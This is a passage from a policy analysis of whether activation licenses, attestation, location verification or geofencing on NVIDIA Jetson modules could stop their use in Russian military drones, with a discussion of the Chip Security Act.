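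| DJI no-fly zones | Drone software and stored map | DJI | Defeated in war; DJI withdrew them in the US |
| NVIDIA mining limiter | Chip, firmware and driver | NVIDIA | Defeated within 15 months, withdrawn after 20 |
| Starlink whitelist | SpaceX's network | Ukraine and SpaceX | Major disruption for months; over 1,000 fraudulent registrations in one case |

Starlink terminals were easier to control because they are useless without SpaceX's satellites. Even after a smuggler got a dish to the front, SpaceX could refuse to serve it at any time. When the SSU found fraudulent registrations, it could have them canceled. NVIDIA, however, could not regain control of a graphics card that a miner had unlocked and kept offline. A Jetson is much more like the graphics card, because in flight it does not depend on any service that NVIDIA could withdraw. An activation license would try to create that kind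 of dependence.

Some limits are also harder than others to defeat many times. Once somebody has written software that removes a limit, thousands of people can copy it for free, but each fraudulent Starlink registration needs another identity and leaves a record that investigators can follow. At $30 each, a thousand registrations cost only $30,000, which an army could easily afford, so the risk of discovery was a bigger obstacle than the price.

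Makers of expensive equipment can afford more elaborate checks. Tsugami's shipments to Russia in 2024 were worth about $300,000 on average. If sending a technician to inspect a relocated machine and enter a code costs $1,000, the visit adds about 0.3% to the cost of a machine at that price. The same visit would cost two and a half times as much as a $399 Jetson kit. A machine tool also stays in one place for years and needs spare parts, so its maker has more chances than NVIDIA to notice that a product has moved.

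Buyers differ in how hard they will try to remove a limit. A hobbyist whose drone won't take off near an airport usually goes somewhere else. A miner with 100 limited cards could double their output by removing the limit, which is equivalent to buying 50 unrestricted cards. A weapons program has a stronger motive than either, and can assign engineers to the problem for months.

A buyer may not have to get around a built-in limit if it can buy an unrestricted rival product. Russia had no equal replacement ready when it lost Starlink, which gave Ukraine time to exploit the gap. Buyers of thermal cameras and machine tools could turn to China, and so can many buyers of edge AI modules, as the Orange Pi drones show.

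Limits do the least harm when the device can measure a clear difference between lawful and unlawful use. For ballistic missiles, that difference is speed. NVIDIA's limiter was designed to detect a particular kind of calculation that gamers did not need. A Jetson has no comparable signal, since inspection drones and attack drones can run the same detection model. A control would have to depend on who has the module or where it is, and mistakes about either would stop honest customers' machines. The companies CISTEC surveyed feared losing sales of small lathes over much less serious problems. A robotics firm worried about a locked Jetson could switch to a Rockchip board.

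## Could a module be made to need permission before it runs?

A Jetson module needs nothing from NVIDIA to run once it has left the warehouse. With an activation license, it would run only while it held a digitally signed permission, which the issuer could decline to renew. NVIDIA could probably build this requirement into future modules, since its chips already contain most of the necessary parts. But a drone that flies once needs so little running time that a single short license, obtained through a front company, would usually be enough.

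### The parts of the lock

The lock relies on digital signatures. A signer keeps one number secret, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that a message came from the signer and that nobody has altered it, but cannot forge a new signed message.

Each module needs its own secret key. The factory writes it into the chip by burning fuses, tiny elements that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. The issuer can then send the module a random number, and the module proves its identity by returning the number signed with its key. A serial number on a label is much weaker proof, because someone can put the label on a dummy that couldn't sign the random number. US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had staged dummy servers with serial-number stickers to deceive inspectors (Avellar and Grunewald, *Near-Term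 Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026).

The second part is secure boot, a start-up check that lets a device run only software signed with an approved key. A small program in the chip's permanent memory checks the signature on the first piece of firmware, which checks the next piece, and so on. The license check would be in this signed firmware. Without secure boot, an owner could load firmware that omits the license check.

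An owner could also try loading an old version of the software, signed before the lock existed. Rollback protection prevents this with a version counter that is stored in fuses and can only increase.

The module also has to measure how long it has been running. An expiry date requires a clock that the owner cannot set back, which is difficult on a board that may spend months without power. A quota of running time is easier, because the chip can count the ticks of its own processor clock. The chip still needs protected memory to record which licenses it has used, or the owner could load the same one repeatedly.

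### What current Jetsons already have

| Part | On Jetson Orin | State on delivery | Who sets it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique chip ID | Yes | Readable | Chip factory |
| Secret device key | Fuses reserved for it | Empty | Product maker or its supplier |
| Secure boot | Yes | Off | Product maker, with its own keys |
| Version counter | 128 steps | Fuse updates off | Product maker |
| Signed identity | Yes, in firmware | No certificate installed | Product maker or its supplier |
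| Activation license | No | – | – |

The company that builds the robot or camera generates the keys, burns a fingerprint of the public key into the Orin module's fuses and signs its own software, according to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* guide. NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide to Enable Secure Boot for Jetson Thor* describes a similar process for the newer Thor modules. Thor accepts up to 16 keys, and the device maker can later revoke 15 of them.

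The product maker is also responsible for the device key. NVIDIA's *Firmware TPM* describes a software-based security module used to verify a device's identity and the software it started with. The product maker or a specialist supplier has to install a secret number and an identity certificate on each device during manufacturing. One supplier advertises an online activation service for this module in *SecEdge SEC-TPM development kits available online now*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum. Registering individual Jetsons over the internet is therefore not a new idea, although this service turns on security features and does not control whether the board may run.

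The version counter on Orin modules has 128 steps, according to NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection*, and its fuses stay unchanged until the product maker opts in by burning a separate fuse. The chip has too few fuses to give each later piece of boot software its own counter.

These arrangements suit a robot maker that wants to keep hackers out of its products. They also suit a drone factory, which would hold the keys to its own drones and could use them to keep investigators from reading a recovered module.

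NVIDIA or a government would have to hold the key to an activation lock. Adding NVIDIA's key to the 16 on a Thor module would not work, because any one of them can approve the boot software and the owner could use another. The check would have to run earlier, in code that the buyer cannot replace. NVIDIA's *Ratcheting*, a guide to one of its older car computers, already distinguishes boot software that NVIDIA owns from software that the product maker owns. The NVIDIA-owned software would be a natural place for the check.

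None of this would affect the modules NVIDIA has already sold, probably millions of them. A customer asked in the developer forum thread *Can BootROM Secure Boot be enabled in the field via OTA* whether it could remotely turn on fuse-based secure boot in devices it had already deployed. NVIDIA's support staff said no, because somebody has to put each device into recovery mode and connect it by cable, which no smuggler would do.

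Unlocked modules could also stay on sale for years. NVIDIA promises to keep each module available for at least five years, and in 2023 it listed the AGX Xavier Industrial as available until July 2031. To end sales of unlocked modules sooner, NVIDIA would have to change these products while they are still on sale or withdraw them early.

### From factory to expiry

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) contains the most detailed public design. The design is not tied to a particular chip, but it is meant to control the chips that train the most advanced AI models, such as NVIDIA's H100 data-center chip. Petrie notes that, according to public documentation, the H100 already seems to have the necessary security features. Suppose NVIDIA adapted the design for Jetsons, and a Hong Kong robotics firm bought fifty of them.

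1. At the factory, NVIDIA gives each module a device ID and a secret key, turns on secure boot and installs firmware that contains the issuer's public key.
2. The robotics firm registers the fifty device IDs with the issuer, along with its name, address and intended use.
3. The issuer checks the firm and signs one license per module. Each license is a small file with the device ID, a license number and the number of clock cycles it allows.
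4. At start-up, the module checks the signature and the device ID. It also checks that the license number is higher than any it has used before. It then permanently records the number and starts work.
5. The module subtracts clock cycles from the allowance as it runs. Before the allowance is gone, the firm applies for another license. The issuer can first demand signed proof that the module has used the earlier ones, so that the firm cannot build up a reserve.
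6. If the issuer refuses, the module stops when the allowance reaches zero and does no more computing until it receives a valid license.

The module never has to be online, which is why this method is called offline licensing in the literature. The firm can email the device IDs to the issuer and load the licenses by hand. Petrie argues that a regulator should decide whether to grant licenses, because a manufacturer might hesitate to refuse its own customers.

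Petrie's example license allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. The Orin Nano's graphics processor runs at about a billion cycles a second, so the license would last

10¹⁵ ÷ 10⁹ = 1,000,000 seconds, or 11.6 days.

The design suits a data-center chip that runs around the clock, but not a robot. In the basic version, a chip loses the rest of its allowance when it is switched off, so a robot that shuts down every night would need a new license each morning. If the chip could record only 128 used licenses, matching the 128 steps in Orin's version counter, the robot would run out in about four months. A drone needs only a few starts for testing and one for the flight, so this limit would hinder an honest owner far more than a weapons maker.

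NVIDIA could avoid the problem by adding protected memory that keeps the remaining allowance when the power goes off. Alternatively, the module could request fresh permission every time it starts, which Petrie suggests for chips without secure memory. That would be inconvenient for anyone running a farm robot where there is no signal.

Stopping the module is also riskier outside a data center. An inspection drone whose module halts in the air may fall on somebody, while a halted server only loses some work. A cautious designer would block the module from running only at its next start-up, but then the module in a weapon already in flight would also keep running.

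*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that an unlicensed chip could either shut down or run at reduced capacity. Slowing the chip would not help, because an Orin Nano running at a tenth of its normal speed could still process 26 images a second with the smallest YOLO26 detector, which is enough to follow a truck.

### Why the proposals concern data centers

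*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a hardened security module on each high-performance AI chip. The security module would stop the chip from running unless its firmware and, where required, its operating license were up to date. CNAS wants these licenses mainly for data-center chips, though it sees some use for limited controls on consumer graphics processors if governments restrict their export.

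RAND, a US research organization, published a working paper by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues in the same month. Its aim is to exempt products otherwise classified under 3A090 or its counterpart for computers, 4A090, according to the full title given in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. A manufacturer would accept a lock in return for easier exports, much as camera makers do under the Wassenaar rules. NVIDIA has little reason to do this for Jetsons, which seldom need an export license.

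A more ambitious idea is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, set out in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024). A separate processor on the device would produce verifiable claims about what the AI chip has done and will do. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, see its greatest advantages in international governance. Two governments that distrust each other could use such claims to check that both are keeping an agreement on AI. That use does not apply to a Russian drone factory, which has no agreement it wants to prove it is keeping.

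Training a large AI model can occupy thousands of chips for months. The owner has to renew the chips' licenses repeatedly during that time, and a refusal halfway through could ruin the project. Inspectors can also visit the building where the chips are kept together. A drone's module works alone for a few hours before the drone explodes, which leaves little time to refuse a renewal or inspect the module.

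Much of this technology does not exist yet, even for data centers. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) cites a recent survey that found mechanisms for enforcing rules, as opposed to monitoring, were still largely policy proposals rather than designs engineers could build. Petrie estimated that a robust firmware version could take six months to develop, while CNAS estimated 18 months to four years for stronger hardware. Nobody seems to have published a comparable design for an edge AI module.

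### A license that outlasts the drone

A Shahed flying at 50 meters a second covers 1,000 kilometers in 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours. If a license allowed 90 days of running time, the flight would use

5.6 ÷ (90 × 24) = 0.26%

of it. An FPV drone that flies 20 kilometers at 30 meters a second needs only 11 minutes. Even Petrie's shorter license would last for about fifty Shahed flights.

A shorter allowance would not distinguish weapons from robots. The allowance would have to be less than 5.6 hours to stop the Shahed before it arrived, and a delivery robot on an eight-hour shift would then need at least two licenses a day. The FPV drone would still have more than enough time to reach its target.

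A front company could get around an expiry date, even though smuggled modules can spend months in transit, by waiting until the modules reached the drone factory before applying for the licenses and forwarding the files. The issuer would see a Hong Kong company asking to activate its own modules, and could learn that they had been smuggled only by checking where they were.

The check on the buyer therefore matters most, and it has the same weakness as the screening distributors already do. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, says that setting up a shell company typically costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days, while exposing one can take years.

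### An attacker who owns the module

A weapons maker could also try to remove the lock. CNAS warns that commercial versions of these security features are not usually designed to resist a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. Unlike a phone thief, who has one device and limited time, a drone factory can buy a crate of modules, work on them for months and throw away the ones it breaks.

The modules' low price helps the attacker. Ruining 100 Orin Nano kits at $399 each costs $39,900, while ruining 100 data-center chips at, say, $30,000 each would cost $3 million. Petrie expects physical attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips, which is an obstacle for a data-center builder. A drone maker can tolerate many more failures. If its technicians destroyed half the modules, each working one would cost $798 plus labor, still well below the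 $1,500 that a module could be worth to the maker of a $500 drone.

Some attacks would not require work on each chip. If attackers found a flaw in the firmware, they could use the same exploit on every module running that version. NVIDIA could fix the flaw in later modules, but a smuggler would have no reason to install the update. Boot protection in this chip family has failed before, including through a flaw that NVIDIA could not repair in devices already sold. An attacker who stole the issuer's private key could sign unlimited licenses. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, so that one stolen key would not be enough.

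CNAS proposes making chips tamper-evident first, so that an attempt to open one leaves permanent marks. This works when inspectors visit and the owner wants to appear compliant. Ukrainian investigators might find the marks in a wreck, but only after the weapon has flown. A module in a drone factory would need to be tamper-proof, which is much harder.

### What an imperfect lock could still do

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes firmware controls as a way to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, not as perfect security. Avellar and Grunewald likewise argue that a check is useful if it makes evasion more expensive. By that standard, a lock might be worthwhile even if a determined attacker can defeat it.

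The issuer could make shell companies more expensive to use by limiting how many modules a new customer can activate. Suppose a shell company costs $3,000 and the issuer allows it ten modules before asking for more evidence. The company then adds $300 to the cost of each module, raising it from $399 to $699. To push the cost above $1,500, the issuer would have to limit new customers to two modules each, which would also block a school ordering a set for a class. The limit would do less to deter people who register as private buyers, because a false identity can cost much less than a company, as the alleged $30 Starlink registrations suggest.

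The issuer could also test large customers after the sale by asking them to return randomly chosen modules at short notice, as Avellar and Grunewald propose for data-center chips. Posting a Jetson would be cheaper than posting a data-center chip, although an honest firm might have to take a robot apart to remove it. A front company that had passed its modules to a drone factory could not easily return the right one, and the secret key would prevent it from sending a substitute.

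Revoking licenses after a module is found in a wreck could still stop other modules from the same buyer. Suppose a front company registers 500 modules for a drone factory, which activates them all on the same day and launches ten drones a day. On day 30, investigators trace a recovered module to the company, and the factory has 200 modules left. With 90-day licenses, it can launch them all by day 50, before the licenses expire. With 30-day licenses, the issuer can refuse to renew them, and the factory loses the use of 40% of its purchase. This timeline is optimistic, because investigators would have to find a wreck with a readable identifier and the issuer would have to act on it immediately. Shorter licenses would also mean more renewals for every honest owner.

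Registration might help investigators more than the lock. The issuer would know who last requested permission for a recovered module, not just who first bought it from NVIDIA. That name might belong to a shell company, but investigators could look up the company's other modules, payments and contact details.

A reseller would also find it harder to claim ignorance. If the robotics firm sold its fifty modules to a trader and kept renewing the licenses in its own name, it would be making false statements to the issuer. Prosecutors could use those statements as evidence that the firm knew something was wrong, which is often the hardest part of an export-control case to prove.

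How much the extra cost matters depends on what else the weapons maker can buy. A buyer who needs thousands of the best data-center chips has few substitutes, but the maker of an FPV drone can buy an Orange Pi, which needs no activation license, and would probably do so long before a Jetson cost $1,500. The lock would cause more trouble for the makers of a weapon like the V2U, at least until they adapted it to another processor or found enough old modules.

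## Could a module prove where it is, or refuse to work in a war zone?

An issuer of activation licenses would want to know whether fifty modules registered to a Hong Kong robotics firm are still in Hong Kong. A good method of checking exists for chips in a data center, which stay in one building with a fast, permanent internet connection, but it fails for a drone because the owner can leave the module offline. A module could instead refuse to work inside certain areas without contacting anyone, but it would have to get its position from equipment that the weapons maker supplies.

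### How a device proves what it is running

Attestation is a signed statement by a device, checkable from afar, of its identity and the software it is running. It takes four steps.

1. A server sends the device a challenge, which is a random number that it has never used before.
2. The device looks up the fingerprints of its software. It computed these at start-up, one for each program before running it. A fingerprint is a short number that changes completely if somebody alters even one bit of the program.
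3. The device signs the random number and the fingerprints with its secret key and sends them back.
4. The server checks the signature and the random number, then compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software.

The random number is new each time, so an owner cannot record a genuine reply and play it back later. The method relies on secure boot and a secret key in each device, but a Jetson Orin ships with neither set up.

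Data centers already use attestation. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a US advocacy group, says NVIDIA markets the feature for its large GPUs and cloud companies use it to verify that nobody has tampered with their customers' work. Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman, wants to use the same kind of check to confirm that chips are still in the data center that bought them, according to S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025).

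The fourth step is harder with edge modules. A cloud company runs a few versions of NVIDIA's firmware and drivers, so the list of approved software is short, but robot makers write their own programs and change them often. If NVIDIA listed only its own firmware, an attack drone would pass the check, because its targeting program runs on the same firmware that other robots use. If NVIDIA also had to approve the programs, every robotics company would have to submit each update for review.

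Attestation also gives no information about where the device is. For that, the server has to time the reply.

### Measuring distance by response time

Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. If a server sends a challenge and gets the reply 10 milliseconds later, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way. The device is therefore within

200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

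of the server. It may be much closer, since routers, detours and the time it takes to sign the reply all add delay.

These delays can only make a device look farther away than it is. A smuggler in China could use a computer in Singapore to receive the challenge and forward it, but the signal would still have to travel to China and back. The computer in Singapore couldn't answer by itself, because only the real chip has the key needed to sign the response.

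The smuggler could shorten the delay a little with a radio link, since signals travel about 50% faster through air than through fiber. A cautious operator would set the server to allow for this, as in the last column of the table.

| Round trip | Farthest possible distance through fiber | Farthest possible distance through air or space |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 ms | 80 km | 120 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
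| 40 ms | 4,000 km | 6,000 km |

A reply within 10 milliseconds often locates a data-center chip precisely enough for export controls. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly is not in China, even by the stricter limit, because Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 kilometers away. Replies to servers in several cities narrow the position further, because the chip has to be close enough to every server to have replied in time.

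The Action Fund says this method can place a chip within about 50 miles, or 80 kilometers. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. Getting within 50 miles with a single server would require a round trip of no more than 0.8 milliseconds, including the chip's reply time. That is realistic only with a server near the data center and a good wired connection.

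Edge modules seldom have a connection fast enough to prove their location precisely. A delivery robot in Berlin would probably answer over a mobile network. If the round trip took 40 milliseconds, the reply would prove only that the robot was within 4,000 kilometers of the server. The Alabuga plant, where Russia builds Shaheds, is about 2,500 kilometers from Berlin. A robot in Berlin could therefore fail to prove that it was in Germany, or even that it was outside Russia.

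A module in a drone doesn't have to reply to a verification server. It can work without a network connection, because its camera and flight controller connect to it by cable and the factory can load its software from a memory card. Some Shaheds do carry modems that use mobile networks, but the drone's maker controls the software and can block the server's address. The server would then receive nothing from the module, wherever it was.

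### Would silence be a warning?

A data-center chip that stops responding is suspicious because its owner paid tens of thousands of dollars for it, wants to keep it in use and normally has it online all day. If it doesn't respond for a month, an inspector can ask to see it.

Edge modules have many innocent reasons to be silent. They may be in a school cupboard, in a warehouse as spare parts, or in a farm robot where there is no signal. Some factories keep their machines off the internet for security. Suppose there are a million modules, 30% of the lawful ones are offline in a given month, and smugglers have diverted another 2,500, all of them silent. The diverted modules then make up

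2,500 ÷ (300,000 + 2,500) = 0.8%

of the silent ones. Investigators would have 120 false leads for every real one.

Grouping the modules by customer would help, because all fifty modules registered to the robotics firm going offline in the same week would be much less common than a single module doing so. The issuer could then ask the firm to return two or three. A front company could prepare for this by saying from the start that its robots work in a mine, or that the modules are stock for resale. It could also keep a few modules in Hong Kong to answer challenges and send back on request, though the issuer could defeat this by choosing which modules to ask for.

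Check-ins would mainly help the seller refuse the buyer's next order. By the time anyone noticed that the first fifty modules were not checking in, they could be in Russia. They would keep working unless they also needed an activation license, and a license that depended on regular contact would also stop a farm robot that lacks a steady connection.

### NVIDIA's tracking software

NVIDIA has begun to use location checks for its largest products. On November 30, 2026, it said that "neoclouds" outside the US, newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs, would have to run its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs and combines reports from the servers with communication delays to assess whether the chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia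 Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News reports that NVIDIA has not said when the requirement starts.

The software lets NVIDIA check on customers who want to keep buying from it. A neocloud that refused to use it could lose its supply of new GPUs, and one that sold a rack of servers to a smuggler would have to explain why the servers had disappeared. A Russian drone factory has no such relationship with NVIDIA, and the traders it buys from may not either. NVIDIA could write similar software for Jetsons, but it would mostly collect the locations of legitimate customers.

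### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon require location checks. In May 2025 Reuters reported that Foster was planning a bill that would have chips tracked after sale and prevent them from starting up if they were not properly licensed. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act that month with Foster among the cosponsors, but later versions of the bill include only the tracking.

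The idea of disabling chips disappeared between two drafts in 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July working draft that mixes old and new wording, includes a study of ways "to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), drafted six weeks later to amend that year's defense bill, omits the study.

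#### Which chips it covers

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act in March 2026. In June, Huizenga (2026) offered a revised text as an amendment to the next defense bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The revised text covers products in classes 3A090 and 4A090 (the main US entries for advanced AI chips and computers), related classes for encryption products, and anything "functionally equivalent or substantially similar". But it excludes any product that is "not designed or marketed for use in a data center".

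Both 2025 drafts of the bill, one from before the committee vote and one from after, have a similar exclusion, so the committee's own version very probably had it too.

No current edge module appears to fall under the Act. Current Jetsons are outside 3A090. If a faster successor fell under 3A090, the Act would still exclude it as long as NVIDIA sold it for robots. The Rockchip and Hailo processors that could replace a Jetson are also outside the Act.

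The June text of the Chip Security Act counts every country under a US arms embargo, including Russia, as a "destination of concern". In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast argued for the bill partly by pointing to the role of advanced AI chips in the fighting in Iran, Russia and Ukraine. The Act would apply to an H100 on its way to Moscow, but not to the modules that investigators have found in Russian drones, such as the Jetson in a Molniya.

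#### What it would require

The Commerce Department would have one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered products that go abroad. The mechanism has to allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the product. The June text allows four kinds:

- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- regular statements from a US company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all of its chips are accounted for;
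- location verification by response time, using a trusted server;
- any other method that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that the chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

The "attestations" in the second item are statements from a company and need no special hardware. A data center without an internet connection could use the first or second method. Commerce could also require different methods in different regions.

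Laiba Rehman, a blogger who supports the bill's aims and has no legal training, criticizes the committee's version in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). She notes that this version calls for "periodic" audits but not surprise ones, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. She also objects to the deadlines. If Congress passed the Act in December 2026, the first requirements could come as late as December 2027. Commerce would then have until December 2028 to decide on improvements and until about December 2030 to require them.

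The wording also became weaker between March and June. According to Rehman's quotations, the committee wanted the final rule to require a report whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip was still in an allowed place, so a data-center chip that stopped responding would have had to be reported to the government. In Huizenga's June text, the rule "may include" such a duty. The June version also makes the basic requirement depend on what Commerce recommends after a study of costs and feasibility, and lets the department waive the requirement if foreign competition makes it too burdensome.

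#### The wording on kill switches and geofencing

The Act states that nothing in the relevant section directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This is less strict than the Action Fund's claim that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The 2025 drafts contain nearly the same sentence. Commerce could not cite the Act as an order to impose geofencing, but the sentence doesn't stop NVIDIA from adding it voluntarily. The June text also preserves Commerce's existing powers under other laws.

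Under a separate clause, the Act does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. Data-center GPUs could do without such changes, because they already have secret keys and can receive a software update. The law would be harder to apply to Jetsons as they are now, because somebody has to install a key in each module by cable.

#### The industry's objections

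NVIDIA's slogan on the subject is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system. Critics compare the Act to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in backdoor for the US government. The Action Fund replies that location software would only measure how long a reply takes and could not read a customer's data or stop the chip. That is true of the design it describes, but any new software that answers messages from outside can contain mistakes.

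The chip industry's other main objection is feasibility. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations have asked for tests on a global scale before any requirement is imposed, and warned that tracking would make American chips less competitive. The Action Fund calls the demand for global tests circular, because nobody can test the system at that scale without deploying it. It also says working prototypes exist on the H100.

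NVIDIA's engineers seem to agree that it can be done. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays a November interview in MIT Technology Review in which Foster said company representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this" during technical discussions. The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm his account. As a cosponsor, Foster has a reason to report such a conversation. But the Action Fund quotes NVIDIA itself as saying that software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop", and less than three weeks after Foster's interview the company announced that it would require some customers to use them.

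None of this shows whether tracking would work on a Jetson, because the prototypes and NVIDIA's software are for data center chips, and Foster was talking about those chips too.

#### From committee to the defense bill

The committee voted 42–0 for the bill on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote, which may have been an earlier step in the same meeting. Either way, both parties supported the bill. The subject had become more urgent a week earlier, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers.

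In July, lawmakers moved to add the Act and two other chip export measures to the annual defense bill, and Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026)). The plan still needed approval from Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee. He signaled his support on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

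Scott was the last lawmaker who had to agree to the plan, Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act now has a good chance of becoming law. As of December 4, the negotiators had not released the final text, which could differ from Huizenga's June version.

Senator Elizabeth Warren said that under the measures, "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". If the final text keeps the exclusion for products outside data centers, the measures will not require Jetsons to be tagged.

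### A geofence needs a position it can trust

Even if the Act covered Jetsons, it would not direct Commerce to require geofencing. NVIDIA could still add it to future modules, or another law could require it. The firmware would contain a map of forbidden areas, check the module's position against it and stop the module from running inside those areas.

A Jetson has no built-in satellite receiver. If a robot needs one, the designer connects it to the carrier board, and the receiver sends its position to the module as short lines of text. The module cannot verify where the text came from, so a drone maker could replace the receiver with a microcontroller that costs a few dollars and reports a position in Munich for the whole flight.

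NVIDIA could build a satellite navigation receiver into the module and have it sign each position with a secret key. This would raise the price and require an antenna, and the drone maker could still feed false signals into the antenna socket. Europe's Galileo satellites now sign the messages they broadcast, which makes it harder to invent a false signal, but an attacker can record genuine signals in one place and replay them in another. A receiver with an accurate clock may notice the delay, but the clock would raise the price further.

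The harder problem is what the module should do when it has no satellite signal. These signals are weak and often do not reach indoors, where many Jetsons work. If the firmware lets the module run without a position, a drone maker can leave out the antenna. If the firmware requires a position, warehouse robots, factory cameras and anything that drives through a long tunnel will stop working.

A possible compromise is to let the module run for a limited time, such as 30 days, after its last trusted position. But a smuggler would only need to obtain a trusted position in Hong Kong and get the module to the front before the 30 days ran out. A shorter limit would stop more smuggled modules, but an indoor robot would have to go outside more often to get a new position.

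Jamming makes this worse at the front. When a drone navigates by camera, the drone maker's own software calculates its position and can pass a false one to the geofence. NVIDIA could trust that position only if it wrote the navigation program, stored the ground images and checked that the camera was looking at real ground instead of a recording.

A geofence that shut the module down in forbidden areas would also let an army disable other people's machines by broadcasting signals that imitated a position in one of those areas. The signals would not affect a drone whose maker had replaced the receiver with a microcontroller. But false signals can reach well beyond the front, so they could shut down a farm drone or a delivery robot in a neighboring country.

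### Where to draw the line

Suppose that NVIDIA solved these problems and every module knew where it was. Somebody would still have to draw the map.

The simplest map of forbidden areas would cover all of Ukraine. That would stop Russian FPV drones that use Jetsons, but also Ukrainian drones that use them. Ukrainian farms, factories and mine-clearing teams could no longer use their Jetsons either. Ukraine faced a similar choice in 2022, when DJI warned that blocking its drones over the country would ground both sides' aircraft.

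A map that blocked modules only inside Russia looks more promising. Russian factories could not easily test their modules, and a module in a Shahed would not start at a launch site in Russia. But Ukraine sends its own long-range drones into Russia, and any Jetsons on board would shut down at the border. Russian FPV crews in occupied Ukraine could also keep using their modules, provided that someone had loaded and tested the software outside Russia.

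The map could instead follow the front line and block use in Russia and the areas it holds. Ukrainian drones would then fail as they crossed the line to reach their targets. The line also moves, and an offline module would keep its old map. Ukraine retook 201 square kilometers in five days in February 2026. A Russian maker would have no reason to install a new map. Even the best location checks, accurate to 20 miles, would be too coarse for a front where both sides fly FPV drones within a few miles of each other.

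Exceptions for approved users would solve some of this. Ukraine could send NVIDIA a list of its modules, much as it registered its Starlink terminals, and the firmware would let those modules work anywhere. But a Starlink terminal has to connect to SpaceX's network, which can check the current list. An offline module would need a signed exemption stored on board. The geofence would then be another form of activation license, with the same risk of front companies and false registrations.

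Wars also start after modules leave the factory. A city that was peaceful when a robot was sold there in 2024 could be a battlefield in 2027. Adding the new war zone to the module's restrictions would require the owner to accept an update that could disable the robot, and anyone planning to use it as a weapon would decline.

### Recognizing a forbidden use

A module that cannot determine its location might still be able to detect what kind of task it is running. NVIDIA's old limiter on cryptocurrency mining worked this way, since mining repeats a particular calculation that games do not need. The July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act also mentioned "workload verification methods", meaning ways to check what a chip is computing, though the August text left them out. In a data center, such a check might look for thousands of chips training one large model, which produces heavy traffic between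 them for weeks. But a single module running a small detector produces no such pattern.

Take a drone that follows a truck by keeping it in the center of the picture. If the image is 640 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, and the truck is 64 pixels to the right of the center, the drone is about

64 ÷ 640 × 60 = 6 degrees

off course, and the software tells the drone to turn right by that much. A camera drone filming a rally car does the same calculation. So does a police drone following a stolen van, and so does an FPV drone about to hit a truck.

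The attack drone closes in while the film crew's drone keeps its distance, but the module has no record of this difference if the separate flight controller handles the speed, as it may. Some civilian drones also close in. For example, a delivery drone that lands on a marker keeps the marker in the center of the picture until the distance is zero.

The firmware could check the neural network instead of the steering, but it could not rely on category names to recognize a military model. An object detector returns a number, such as 7, and a separate list gives that number a name, such as "tank". A weapons maker can change the name to "tractor" without affecting the drone's aim. NVIDIA could collect fingerprints of known military models, as antivirus companies do with harmful programs, but one more round of training would change a model's fingerprint.

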